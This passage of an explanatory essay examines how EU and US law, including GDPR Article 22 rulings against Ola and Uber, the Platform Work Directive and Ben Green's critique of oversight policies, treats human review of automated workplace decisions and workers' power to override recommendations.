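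The judgment matters for bankers who have to explain decisions they did not really make. Their signature on a refusal does not by itself prove that a human decided. How strongly a bank draws on a score depends on its practice, and a rule that staff must justify every departure from the score would presumably be evidence that the bank draws on it strongly.

The Amsterdam court had reasoned similarly in the Ola case. Ola scored drivers on their probability of fraud. Because the score itself had significant effects on drivers, the court examined whether software alone had produced it. The court said that human oversight must be "meaningful and not merely symbolic".

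Regulators have also enforced Article 22 at work. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) describes how Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations but has appealed against the fine. The fine is the second-largest ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026).

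### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), comes closest to the work rules described above. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing so.

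Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive also covers overriding a system's decision without penalty. Workers can ask for an explanation from a named contact person with the authority to discuss the decision, and can request a review. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how their systems' decisions affect workers. They must also consult these representatives before deploying the systems or substantially changing them, but do not need their consent.

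The protection for overrides applies only to the staff who oversee the system. It does not cover a courier who ignores a suggested route because the road is flooded, even though the courier is using the same kind of judgment.

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 did so on time: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and a few more already had laws that met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft by 1 December. The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four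 EU countries met the deadline*).

### Which workers the law covers

These laws apply very differently to three workers who follow recommendations:

| Worker | AI Act, once its duties apply | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace operator | Probably not, unless the software is a safety component | No, because the decision concerns steel | No |
| Bank employee using a credit score | Yes, if the bank assigns them to oversee it | Protects the applicant | No |
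| Courier whose app assigns deliveries | Yes, if it assigns them according to the courier's behaviour | Protects the courier from significant automated decisions | Yes |

The furnace operator has the least protection because the law mostly concerns AI that makes decisions about people. The operator's authority over zone 3 therefore depends mainly on the mill's own rules, the employment contract and any agreement with a union. The law would be more relevant if the software evaluated operators by how often they refused its advice.

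American law is less uniform. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. California's privacy regulations took effect the same month, but employers have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

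California's definition comes close to effective authority because it includes information, skill and power to decide, but it leaves out time and freedom from penalty. In October 2025, the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

### Oversight as a cover for bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green thinks that requiring oversight can therefore make things worse, because it makes a flawed system seem safe enough to use and shifts blame from the agencies and companies behind the system to the frontline worker who was supposed to catch its errors.

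The Uber case shows how this could happen. If Uber had employed one person to approve 400 suspensions in an eight-hour day, the reviewer would have had an average of 72 seconds for each driver. Uber could then have said that a person made each decision, and the reviewer would have been an obvious person to blame for a wrong one. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls for scrutiny of the assumption that overseers have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override a system.

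Courts can reject token review, as the Amsterdam court did, but only if someone brings a case, and a court may find it hard to tell from a log whether a reviewer thought about a decision. Human oversight does sometimes work. Call workers in Allegheny County departed from miscalculated risk scores more often than from accurate ones, so removing the workers would have left some children worse off.

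Rather than simply remove the human, Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. At the mill, the simulator test with planted errors could provide this evidence. If operators missed most of the errors, the mill could not list human review as a safeguard. This approach answers much of the objection, but it would be expensive for small employers, and a test with alert operators could overestimate how well they perform after a year.

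### Rights for consumers and rules for workers

*Data Laws at Work* objects that European law gives workers rights better suited to consumers. Consumers who learn how a shop uses personal data can go elsewhere, but workers who learn how their employer's software works usually still have to follow its instructions, because the law lets employers direct their staff and most people cannot afford to leave. The essay therefore argues that job certainty, secure pay and dignity matter more to workers than transparency.

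It also argues that disclosure soon loses its value, because the software can compare workers with one another and keep changing its rules. Amazon's warehouse systems, for example, reportedly marked workers for dismissal if their productivity fell into the lowest quarter. Even if every worker knew this rule and worked harder, some would still be in the lowest quarter.

The drivers who sued Ola won the right to know the main criteria behind its decisions. Ola then listed factors such as a driver's cancellation history, distance from the customer and fraud score, but did not say how much each counted. The rules had also changed in the three years since the drivers' first request. Uber lost a similar case, but when the essay was written it had paid a large penalty instead of providing adequate information. The essay concludes that the law should prohibit harmful practices instead of only exposing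 them.

There are good replies to this, some of which the essay itself accepts. Requests for data have helped individual drivers get their jobs back, and evidence of how closely an app controls drivers can help them prove that they are employees. Unions and campaign groups supported the drivers who won in court, and they can also use information that would mean little to one driver. Disclosure may therefore be more useful as a bargaining tool than as an individual right, though about 77% of workers across EU countries do not belong to a union.

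Lawmakers must also identify the harmful practice before they can prohibit it. This is fairly easy for automatic dismissal but harder for a furnace recommendation, which may save gas and help a tired operator. Prohibiting the recommendation would be excessive, but a narrower rule could stop the mill from using the number of refusals in decisions about pay or dismissal while still letting engineers study them.

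Such a rule would also make transparency more useful. An operator who learns that a recommendation is meant to save gas can act on this only if the mill lets operators choose a different setting without being penalized.
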